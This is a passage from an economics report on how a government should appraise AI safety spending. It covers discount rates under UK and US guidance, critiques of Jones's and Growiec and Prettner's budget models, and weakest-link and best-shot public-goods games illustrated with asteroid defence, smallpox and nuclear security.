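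The American share of 26% is fairly uncertain. The OECD also publishes a world average value of $2.7 million, about twice the result of scaling the American value down to average world income. Using that average with the OECD's $8.5 million for the United States reduces the American share to about 13%. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, by Pega, Momen and colleagues, adjusted incomes for price differences between countries and gave a world average of 3.76 million international dollars. With incomes measured that way, the American share of the world total would be around 15%.

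The share of the global benefit that goes to Americans shows how much of that benefit the appraisal ignores, but it doesn't affect whether the spending is worthwhile for the United States. Spending passes the national test if the benefit to the country's own people, in dollars, exceeds what the country pays. Suppose the British government can spend $1 billion either on a road that brings British drivers $800 million in benefits or on an AI programme that cuts the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. Only the AI programme passes, because it is worth $1.3 billion to Britain, even though less than 1% of the people it protects are British and all of the road's benefits stay in Britain.

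A small population makes the test harder to pass at a given price. Before discounting, a $10 billion programme breaks even for the United States if it cuts the risk by 0.0004 percentage points. Canada would need a cut of about 0.006 points, Britain 0.008 and Singapore 0.035. A programme that fails the test for each country alone may still be worth funding jointly. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone. Singapore could also look for a cheaper programme. A cut of a thousandth of a point is worth about $290 million to its residents, so if specialised research could deliver that for $100 million, Singapore should fund it, even though more than 99.9% of the people it protects live elsewhere.

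## Choosing the discount rate

A government that pays for AI safety today may not see the benefit for years, and the discount rate determines how much that delay reduces the programme's value. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, discounting over ten years at 7% cut the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion. The UK Treasury's standard rate was 3.5% for more than twenty years and fell to 3% in October 2026. Official rates differ because economists disagree about why future money should count for less. Britain discounted future money partly because a catastrophe might occur, which is a problem when appraising a project meant to prevent one.

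### How Britain arrived at 3.5%

The Treasury took its rate from the Ramsey formula, after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a guide for officials, gives the formula in a form equivalent to this:

**r = δ + μg + L**

Here r is the yearly discount rate after removing inflation, and δ (delta) is impatience, the preference for having something now even if people will be no richer later. The Treasury set δ at 0.5%, which makes a benefit ten years away count for about 5% less than the same benefit today.

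The middle term, μg, allows for people getting richer. Here, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person, which the Treasury put at 2%, and μ (mu) measures how fast an extra pound loses value to people as they consume more. The Treasury set μ at 1, which means that someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra pound. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in 35 years, so an extra pound then would do half as much good as one now. With these values, μg is 2%.

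The last term, L, allows for catastrophes and other large risks that officials don't normally include in an appraisal. A new hospital provides no further benefits if an unrelated disaster destroys it in its fifth year. The Treasury set L at 1%, so the discount rate is 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

The evidence for these values is imprecise. The Treasury's guide cites studies that put impatience from 0% to 1% and μ from 1 to 1.5. Consumption per person grew by 2.2% a year between 1949 and 2016, but by only 1.7% a year in the last twenty years of that period. Combining the lowest of these values gives a discount rate of 2.7%, and combining the highest gives 5.3%.

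### What a yearly 1% chance of catastrophe implies

If L were simply the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the country would have about a 10% chance of suffering one within ten years and a 63% chance within a century. Ord, a philosopher known for taking such risks seriously, estimates the risk at one in six per century, or about 0.18% a year. The Treasury's figure is more than five times as high.

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) says that L mixed existential risk, individuals' risk of dying and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. L also included a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. It was therefore not a Treasury prediction of ruin.

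That vagueness does little harm in the appraisal of a hospital, but it can distort the appraisal of a programme to prevent a catastrophe. One possible error is to allow for other catastrophes twice. Suppose that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 2076 if no other catastrophe happens first. If the chance of some other catastrophe is 1% each year, the country has about a 60% chance of reaching 2076 without one, so the overall chance of an AI catastrophe that year is about 0.06%. An official who uses 0.06% to calculate the benefits has already allowed for the other dangers. If the official then discounts at a rate that includes L, they are allowed for again and the effective figure falls below 0.04%.

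Another error is to treat the danger as fixed when the programme would lower it. If a programme cut the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, the country's chance of getting through a century would rise from about 37% to 40%. This would make it more likely that people are around to use everything else the government builds. An official who discounts at L = 1% both with and without the programme is assuming, in that part of the calculation, that the programme doesn't reduce the risk.

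Analysts can avoid the double count by estimating the danger year by year, with and without the programme, and taking it out of the discount rate. If L reflected only the risk of catastrophe, removing it would lower the old British rate from 3.5% to 2.5%. The $1.27 trillion, ten years away, would then be worth $992 billion today instead of $900 billion. The true correction is smaller because part of L had nothing to do with catastrophe, so over ten years the double count lowers a programme's estimated value by at most about a tenth.

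### The 2026 review

In December 2025 the Treasury appointed the economists Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter to review the discount rate. They reported in June 2026 and recommended a standard rate of 3%.

Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and left impatience at 0.5%, which gives 2.375%. They then subtracted 0.5% for rare economic disasters, leaving 1.875%. Inflation-protected government bonds, a survey of experts and other countries' guidelines all pointed to about 2%, so they recommended 2% for benefits that carry no risk. Adding 1% for the risk in an ordinary public project brings the total to 3%.

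The possibility of disaster now lowers the discount rate, whereas the old formula raised the rate to account for it. Both adjustments make sense, but for different disasters. If a catastrophe might leave nobody to use a hospital, the hospital's future benefits should count for less. If it might leave people alive but much poorer, each pound will help them more, so it is worth setting more aside for them.

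Freeman and Groom also kept L at 1%, but redefined it as a premium on projects whose benefits come mainly when people are already doing well. A railway, for example, carries most passengers in a boom, when an extra benefit matters least to them. Private investors demand a higher return from assets that behave this way, and Freeman and Groom think governments should too. They estimated the premium at about 0.5% from models of public welfare and 1.9% from financial markets, while the experts they surveyed favoured about 1%. The 1% is therefore a compromise between these estimates and no longer stands for the chance that everyone dies. On this reading, an AI appraisal can use the 3% rate without counting the catastrophe twice.

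The same reasoning supports a lower rate for projects whose benefits are greatest when times are bad. Freeman and Groom call these projects social insurance, and give pandemic preparedness and measures to avert the largest terrorist attacks as examples. For such projects they replace the 1% charge with a 0.5% reduction, which gives a rate of 1.5%. A department would need the Treasury's explicit consent to use this rate.

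### What the Treasury adopted

The Treasury announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget on 28 October, and the Treasury updated the Green Book's approach to discounting the same day. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years.

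Ministers did not accept the other three recommendations, even in part. The standard 3% rate is settled policy, but the 1.5% rate for social insurance may not be. Anyone appraising AI safety spending should check the Treasury's formal response and the October edition of the Green Book before using the 1.5% rate, and should use 3% in the main case unless the Treasury agrees to a lower rate.

### Whether AI safety is social insurance

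AI safety fits much of Freeman and Groom's definition. Like pandemic preparedness, it is meant to reduce a severe danger to the whole of society. Research and testing would prevent the disaster instead of helping people through it, but they still fit because counter-terrorism does the same and is one of Freeman and Groom's examples.

The case is strongest for disasters that leave many survivors. Suppose an AI-enabled attack ten years from now would halve incomes, and the government can pay today for backup systems that would then deliver £100 million of food and power. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose income has halved. Weighting the help this way adds about 140% to its value, whereas cutting the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% adds only 16% over ten years. The special rate is a rough adjustment, and it adds far too little to the value of a project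 that helps only in a disaster this bad.

One argument against the lower rate is that AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it improves quickly, and rapid improvement would probably also make people richer. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought a catastrophe by 2030 was much more likely if progress was rapid. Much of the benefit of AI safety may therefore come in futures where incomes are rising fast when a catastrophe would otherwise strike. Whether those futures count as bad times depends on what the catastrophe would have done to its survivors.

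The reason for the 1.5% rate doesn't apply to the risk of extinction. Insurance is valuable because it delivers money to people when they are poor, and extinction leaves no poor survivors for whom a pound would be worth more. Preventing extinction lets people carry on living at whatever income they would otherwise have had, and they may well be richer than people today. For this part of the danger, an ordinary rate without any allowance for the catastrophe itself is therefore easier to defend.

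It is reasonable to discount survival over ten years because most of the people who pay for the programme are the people whose lives it might save. The rate reflects how they would trade money now against safety later, and it doesn't make their later lives less important. Over a century, almost everyone who benefits will never have paid for the programme, and the impatience of today's taxpayers is a poor reason to give those people less weight.

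Freeman and Groom advise against relying on standard discounting for irreversible losses. They recommend real options methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. They were discussing the natural environment, but their advice applies with more force to human extinction. A ministry can start an AI safety programme now and stop it in five years if the danger turns out to be small, but if it waits those five years, it can't undo a catastrophe that happens in the meantime. This is a reason to spend something early, though not to commit the whole budget at once, because five years of research may also show where the money would do more good.

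For projects large enough to change economic growth, Freeman and Groom would replace the standard discount rate with what they call explicit welfare analysis. For AI, officials would describe several futures, estimate how many people would be alive in each and how well they would live, and work out how the programme changes the probability of each. Although a $10 billion request is small next to a national budget, the event it is meant to prevent is large enough to justify a simple version of this exercise.

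### Lives and money

The old British rules already used a lower discount rate for lives than for money. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury told officials to discount effects on health and life at 1.5%, which is the 3.5% headline rate without its 2% wealth effect, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable to people as they get richer. At 1.5%, the $1.27 trillion of avoided deaths would have a present value of $1.09 trillion, so a British official would have valued the American package much more highly than the headline rate suggests.

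Freeman and Groom want to abolish the separate health rate. Officials would instead convert lives into money for each future year, let the value of a life rise over time and then discount at the standard rate. Freeman and Groom think about 2% annual growth in that value could be an acceptable default. With a 3.5% discount rate, the two methods give nearly the same answer. With a 3% rate and 2% growth, the benefit is about $1.15 trillion. But if officials move from the old health rate to 3% and forget to raise the value of a life, the benefit falls from $1.09 trillion to $945 billion, even though the Treasury has cut its headline rate.

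An official could also overstate the benefit. Letting the value of a life grow by 2% a year while discounting at the 1.5% social insurance rate would make the benefit $1.33 trillion, so saving these lives in ten years would be worth more than saving them today. But the value of a life rises because people are getting richer, while the low rate is for benefits that arrive when people have become poorer. An official who uses both has to explain which future each one applies to.

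Some health economists doubt that lives and money should be combined in one calculation. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes points out that people can't trade, save or bank health as they can money. That is a fair objection to discounting years of healthy life directly, but it has less force here because the value of a statistical life is already an amount of money that people would give up for safety.

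### American rates

The standard US rates include no catastrophe term. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which President Trump's order of January 2025 restored, tells agencies to calculate the effects of regulations at both 3% and 7%. The 7% rate is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax, and it suits policies that take money away from such investment. The 3% rate is an estimate, based on government bond returns, of how people trade consumption now against consumption later, and it suits policies that people pay for by consuming less. The Biden administration's version used 2%, at which the $1.27 trillion is worth $1.04 trillion.

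Circular A-94 covers spending programmes, so its rates matter more for an AI safety budget. The 1992 version set a standard rate of 7%. The 2023 version replaced this with 3.1%, which is 2% for benefits without risk plus 1.1% for risk. Freeman and Groom later made a very similar recommendation for Britain. The 2025 order concerned regulations, so an American official should confirm which version of A-94 is in force before discounting a spending programme. The benefit of the package would be $936 billion at 3.1%, almost 50% more than at 7%.

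### Ten years and fifty

The table shows what $1.27 trillion of benefits arriving in ten or fifty years would be worth today at each discount rate, holding the value of a life fixed.

| Discount rate | Where it comes from | Benefits in 10 years | Benefits in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Higher US rate for regulations | $646 billion | $43 billion |
| 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | UK standard rate until October 2026 | $900 billion | $251 billion |
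| 3% | Lower US rate for regulations | $945 billion | $290 billion |
| 3%, then 2.5% after year 30 | Standard rate in the UK review | $945 billion | $319 billion |
| 1.5%, then 1% after year 30 | Social insurance rate in the UK review | $1,090 billion | $666 billion |

The British rates fall after thirty years because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. At 1%, $100 due in a hundred years is worth about $37 today, and at 5% it is worth less than $1. The average is about $19, which is equivalent to a single rate of 1.7%, well below the 3% midpoint. The further ahead the benefit, the more the average depends on the lower rate.

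At ten years, the choice of rate matters less than most other inputs. The highest value in the ten-year column is 1.7 times the lowest, whereas moving from Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the cut in risk to their preferred one multiplies the benefit by five. Their package, which costs up to $400 billion, passes the cost-benefit test at every rate in the table and would still pass at 12%.

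At fifty years, the highest value is about 15 times the lowest, so the choice of rate alone can determine whether the package passes. It would pass only at the social insurance rate. With a single constant rate, it would break even at about 2.3%. However, if the value of a life rose with incomes, and incomes grew at 2%, the benefit at the review's standard rate would be about $860 billion, more than twice the cost.

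The better column to use depends on when the programme would reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts put most of the danger after 2030. If research would make AI systems safer for decades, officials should count its benefits in those later years and estimate the benefit for each period separately instead of assigning it all to one date.

For the invented country, the $10 billion programme would break even before discounting if it cut the risk by 0.004 percentage points. If the benefit arrives in ten years, the required cut rises to 0.005 points at 3% and 0.008 points at 7%. If it arrives in fifty years, the required cut is 0.016 points at the review's standard rate and 0.12 points at 7%. A ministry that expects the danger around the 2070s therefore has to defend its discount rate as well as its estimate of how much risk the programme would remove. If it expects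 the danger within ten years, it can concentrate on that estimate.

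## Modelling how large the budget should be

A cost-benefit test can show that a $10 billion programme is worth its price, but the ministry still has to decide how much to spend in total. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers a model for choosing that total. Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses American figures and, like Shulman and Thornley, gives no weight to future generations in the main case.

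Jones begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. Americans stayed at home and closed businesses, which cost nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The death rate was around 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that high, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

The comparison is loose, and Jones doesn't rely on it heavily. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up. The 0.3% is also the toll that remained after the precautions, not the risk they removed.

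The value of a statistical life is a better guide. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Because that sum covers the whole rest of a person's life, Jones spreads it over the years before the danger arrives, which comes to about 5% of income a year over two decades. But this is what people would pay to remove the entire risk, which no available measure would do.

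### From a price to a budget

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger arrives once, at the end of a ten-year period. Spending more on safety means living less well for those ten years in return for a better chance of surviving them. The best budget is the one at which the last dollar of safety is worth exactly the dollar of consumption it costs. Jones turns this condition into a rule:

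**share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a plausible minimum, which means that doubling the budget would remove about 0.7% of the risk. The calculation uses a risk of 1% and values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 per person per year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be best to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

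The rule is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending grows. For the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that, cutting the risk to 0.75%. Jones also lowers the value of life to about 122 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the danger arrives and because later years count for slightly less.

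With these inputs, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The budget falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of today's.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk and $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%.

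That 1% has become the headline figure. Gilson (2026) reported it as more than $310 billion a year in a January article for Stanford's business school. Spending that much would put AI safety on a par with American spending on climate change, which is 0.6–1.2% of GDP according to an estimate cited in Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. Andrew Leigh repeated both the 1% and the 8% in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published.

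### A mismatch in the units

The 15.8% doesn't fit the model's own inputs. Removing all the avoidable risk would be worth 0.5% × 122, or about 0.6 of a year's income. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost the typical person about 1.6 years' income and remove only two thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 of a year's income.

The cause is a mismatch of units. The March 2025 draft calculates what the spending achieves over a ten-year period, in which the person makes ten yearly payments. But it measures the value of life in single years of consumption when comparing it with the cost, as if the period lasted one year. The draft therefore counts the cost once and the effect for ten years. Jones's August 2025 slides use the same equations and inputs, and the abstract of Jones's published chapter still gives at least 1% of GDP as the result in most cases.

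If income is measured in ten-year blocks, the value of life must be too, which makes it 12.2 blocks instead of 122 years. The table shows the effect of this correction, with Jones's other baseline inputs unchanged. Jones reports the first three figures in the middle column. The other figures are not from Jones and come from solving the same equation again.

| Risk over the decade with no spending | Best yearly budget, March 2025 draft | Best yearly budget, units corrected |
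|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

At a 1% risk, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. The first dollar pays for itself at a risk of about 2.4%, and the best budget reaches 1% of GDP at a risk of about 2.6%. The model treats consumption as equal to GDP, although American consumption is about two thirds of GDP. Measuring the value of life against GDP would raise the 2.4% threshold to about 3.6%.

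In the simulations, with the same ranges of inputs, the share of runs in which spending nothing is best rises from a third to roughly 85%. If the risk could be anything up to 10%, as in one of Jones's variations, spending nothing would be best in about half of the runs.

These thresholds are high for a single decade. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI comes to about 1% per decade, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for 2030 is also about 1% if progress is rapid. The corrected model doesn't justify any budget at that level of risk, though it would still justify an enormous one for a minister who accepted Hinton's 10–20% and expected the danger within ten years.

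### What the first dollars buy

Jones's simple rule has the same problem with units, but the corrected rule still implies that a country facing a 1% risk should spend something. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, restated the rule in dollars as 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,000 per person, and put two question marks over the step. That $1,000 is a total for the whole period. Spread over ten years, it is $100 per person a year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States.

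The rule and the full model differ because they make opposite assumptions about how much small budgets achieve. Under the rule, every doubling of the budget removes the same fraction of the risk, so going from $1 billion to $2 billion achieves as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, and the first few billion dollars are extremely productive. The full model assumes that returns diminish very slowly at first. Its first dollar does only 1.4 times as much good as the average dollar in the first year's worth of GDP, as though the best research project in the field were barely better than the ten-thousandth.

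Neither assumption comes from data, though the rule is probably closer to the truth while the field is small and good projects lack funding.

Shulman and Thornley guessed that spending $400 billion, most of it on pandemics, would reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's curve, the same sum would reduce a 1% risk by less than 0.01 points. This gap matters more than any difference in how the two calculations value lives.

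A ministry can avoid choosing a curve by asking what a proposed budget would have to achieve. In the August slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that is $1 trillion. At Jones's adjusted value of life, the lives of all Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion in total, so to break even the spending would have to cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, which is 1/23 of a 1% risk or 1/115 of a 5% risk. A budget of $10 billion a year would need a tenth of that reduction, or 1/230 of a 1% risk.

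A more recent model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), suggests that safety could require a much smaller sacrifice, which it measures in computing power instead of GDP. In the model, an AI laboratory starts with 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. A regulator can move some of the customers' share into safety research during an 18-month period of very rapid progress. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services during that period, and more of the safety work is done early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%.

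That is a fall of 11 percentage points for two months of AI services, whereas in Jones's baseline a year of the entire economy's output buys a quarter of a point. Gan presents the result as a conditional scenario built on judgments about risk, so it is no better than Jones's as evidence of what safety research can do. But it shows that a government's safety budget may be a poor measure of its effort, because in Gan's scenario the laboratory's customers bear the cost and the public accounts would show little more than the regulator's salaries.

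### One nation's money and the world's risk

In Jones's model, the same people pay for safety, receive the benefit and determine how large the risk is. This assumption would fit a world government. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a published comment on Jones's paper, points out that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. Chevalier thinks the natural reading is that each national government pays on behalf of its own citizens, in proportion to GDP.

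When applied to one country, the model assumes that only that country's spending reduces the risk. With Jones's inputs, the invented country could cut the world's risk from 1% to 0.75% by spending one year's national income, $2 trillion. The United States would have to spend about $31 trillion for the same reduction. This implies that a dollar achieves about fifteen times as much when the smaller country spends it, but safety researchers don't become more productive because a smaller country pays their salaries. Jones's results as a share of GDP therefore don't apply to smaller countries, and even for the United States they leave out what other countries might spend.

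Chevalier also questions whether Covid and ordinary safety rules are good evidence of what a government would pay to reduce AI risk. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that reduces the risk of extinction can't reserve the benefit for its own citizens.

Asteroid defence is a closer comparison, and the United States has spent little on it. Chevalier roughly estimates that $3 billion, a generous figure for the total spent, cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 12 in a million. Across 340 million people, that avoids about 4,000 expected deaths at $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million benchmark for the same ten-year horizon. Low public support doesn't explain the gap, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023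 Pew survey thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

The asteroid figure helps predict what governments will do, but it is weaker evidence about what they should do, because a government can underspend on asteroids for the same reasons it underspends on AI. Chevalier suggests that voters struggle to judge very small probabilities and that other countries free-ride. Alternatively, people may really regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. If so, every estimate that multiplies the population by the value of a statistical life is too high, including Shulman and Thornley's.

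### The price of removing the risk altogether

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much larger numbers than Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity after AI has taken over society's main decisions. Growth is then very fast, but the AI may not share human goals. They ask what fraction of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to be certain that the AI shares those goals.

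Assuming growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would still give up more than 10% of consumption every year if the danger were only a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

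Giving up 87.5%, or seven eighths, of consumption is less strange than it looks. Consumption that grows by 30% a year becomes eight times larger in about seven years, so the sacrifice sets humanity back about seven years. Accepting that delay to avoid a one-in-ten chance of extinction is reasonable, though people would find the first few years very hard.

The price is still 71% with 5% growth, so fast growth isn't the only reason it is high. The results imply that Growiec and Prettner set today's consumption at about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, which makes being alive extremely valuable. If it were 50 times the minimum, the price would fall to 75% with 30% growth and to about 43% with 5% growth. Both are still very large, but the second is half the headline figure.

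These figures are the most the planner would pay for complete safety, not proposed budgets, and the calculation leaves out whether money can buy that safety. A person might pay almost everything they own for a cure for a fatal illness and still be right to refuse a $50,000 treatment that doesn't work. The risks are also conditional on AI having taken over, so someone who thinks a takeover has a one-in-ten chance of happening should treat a 10% risk after it as a 1% risk today. Because the planner acts for everyone on Earth, the result doesn't show what share a single country should pay.

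### Inferring concern for foreigners from aid budgets

Jones's model leaves out foreigners, but most rich countries spend some money on saving foreign lives. In one extension of the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption, foreign aid that saves lives and AI safety. The extension estimates how much people care about foreigners from the consumption they give up for existing aid, then applies the same concern to the billions of foreigners whom AI safety would protect. This raises the best safety budget from 1.8% of GDP to 4%.

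There are 23 foreigners for every American, so for the United States this is equivalent to giving each foreigner about a twentieth of the weight of an American. The extension starts from Jones's 1.8%, so it needs the same correction for units. When the totals are spread over ten years, the increase is from about 0.18% to 0.4% a year.

Aid budgets are an uncertain guide to how much a government values foreign lives. Governments also give aid to win allies and support exporters, which would make their concern look greater than it is. If a health programme saves a life for $5,000, funding it shows only that the government values that life at $5,000 or more. A government that valued foreign lives at $500,000, a twentieth of the American value, would be expected to expand its aid budget until it ran out of ways to save lives so cheaply, but several governments have been cutting theirs. A ministry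 should therefore keep this addition for foreign lives out of its main figure.

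## Finding out how national efforts combine

Jones's model leaves out other countries' spending, but several states will spend something, and what the hypothetical country's $10 billion achieves depends partly on what they fund. If another state has already found a way to keep advanced AI under control, finding it again adds nothing, but a second team testing new AI models may still catch flaws that another state's team missed.

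*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) set out three rules for how separate contributions can combine into a shared result. A best-effort good depends on the largest contribution, a total-effort good on the sum of all contributions, and a weakest-link good on the smallest. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort, everyone gets 9 under the best-effort rule, 16 under total-effort and 2 under weakest-link. The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

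### How each rule changes the incentives

Suppose countries A and B can each spend either $10 billion or nothing on safety, and full protection is worth $16 billion to each. The tables show each country's net gain in billions of dollars. The numbers are invented, and only the rule changes between tables.

Under the best-effort rule, one country's spending fully protects both.

| Best effort | B pays | B doesn't pay |
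|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 6, B 6 | A 6, B 16 |
| A doesn't pay | A 16, B 6 | A 0, B 0 |

A gains $6 billion by paying, whatever B does. If A waits, it gains $16 billion if B pays and nothing if B doesn't. So A should pay if B won't, but it does better on average by waiting if it thinks B is more than 37.5% likely to pay. If each country puts the other's chance of paying at 50%, both wait and neither gets any protection.

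Under the total-effort rule, each country's $10 billion buys half of the protection, worth $8 billion to each.

| Total effort | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 6, B 6 | A −2, B 8 |
| A doesn't pay | A 8, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

A is $2 billion better off not paying, whether or not B pays. The same is true for B, so neither pays, although each would gain $6 billion if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A country with a bigger stake can have reason to pay regardless of what the other does. If full protection were worth $24 billion to A, the half provided by A's own spending would be worth $12 billion, and A would pay whether or not B did.

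Under the weakest-link rule, there is no protection unless both pay.

| Weakest link | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 6, B 6 | A −10, B 0 |
| A doesn't pay | A 0, B −10 | A 0, B 0 |

Neither country can free-ride, because a country that stops paying loses its own protection. But mistrust could still keep a country from paying, since A should pay only if it thinks B is more than 62.5% likely to pay too.

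Hirshleifer concluded that public goods fall short of the ideal least under the weakest-link rule, more under the total-effort rule, and most under the best-effort rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the expected pattern, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-effort rule.

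Barrett is more hopeful about best efforts. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he argues that an all-or-nothing good will probably get funded if its value to a single country exceeds the whole cost. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's result, because one motivated country is enough to get a best-effort good started but will spend too little for the world as a whole, as the owner of the lowest house on the flooded lane built too small a wall.

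The weakest-link rule also looks worse when countries differ. If protection were worth only $7 billion to B, B would refuse to spend $10 billion on it even if A had already paid. A could solve this by giving B $4 billion, which would leave A $2 billion and B $1 billion better off.

### Asteroids

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort problem, since one successful mission protects everyone. The Resources article *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that if a massive asteroid were due to hit Earth in 25 years, a single country would find it worthwhile to pay for the whole deflection. Nobody has found such an asteroid, so the spending to date shows what a state will pay to guard against a danger that may never come.

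The United States has spent a modest amount on planetary defence. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for it, about 90 cents per American. Most of that was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids and comets near Earth's orbit. Congress then gave the telescope $300 million, more than the $266.3 million requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. Dreier's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (2026) notes that the next year's request kept the telescope, even though the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46%.

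But the work is well behind schedule. Congress wanted NASA to find 90% of nearby objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45%, according to its Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Funding constraints had delayed the telescope's launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. One full-time civil servant was overseeing the planetary defence office.

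This is roughly what Barrett and Hirshleifer would predict. One state pays for something that protects every other state, and it pays too little to meet its own target. But the delay doesn't prove free-riding, since a country might reasonably take its time over such a small risk. Every extra telescope can also add to the catalogue, so the search is not a pure best effort.

### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link good, because the disease could spread again from any country where it survived. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors provided $98 million and the countries where smallpox was still endemic provided $200 million. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Donald Henderson, who led the World Health Organization's campaign, as saying that most of those countries spent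 little more than they were already spending to control the disease.

The donors had a selfish reason to help, because rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home but kept vaccinating in case it came back. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the American gain from eradication at $150 million a year, so the United States could have paid the donors' entire $98 million itself and recovered the money in about eight months.

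Even so, the money was hard to raise. According to Disease Control Priorities, the World Health Organization's members only very narrowly approved a budget of $2.4 million a year. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, says that theory gave little reason to expect free-riding. One explanation is that the campaign involved two kinds of good. Eliminating the disease followed the weakest-link rule, but a dollar of aid was equally useful whoever gave it, so each donor could hope that another would pay. In an earlier chapter, Barrett puts more weight on governments' failure to understand how much they would save. He advises future campaigns to show each country its own financial gain as well as the world's. A national-only appraisal of AI safety would show a country its own gain.

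Barrett's estimate that the benefits were 459 times the cost includes only the donors' money in the cost. Adding the other $200 million lowers the ratio to about 150, though much of that money would have gone to smallpox control anyway.

### Nuclear material

The weakest-link rule applies to nuclear security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out that terrorists who want material for a bomb will go where it is most vulnerable, so good security in one country helps little if another country's is poor. NTI (2023) counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material.

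The United States pays to secure such material beyond its borders. The *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* from NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, puts the budget of its Global Material Security programme at $492.0 million in 2025 and $525.3 million in 2026, or about $1.50 per American each year. This is a large-scale example of the side payment from A to B. But for 2027 the agency requested $390.6 million, a cut of 26%, while asking for 35% more for weapons.

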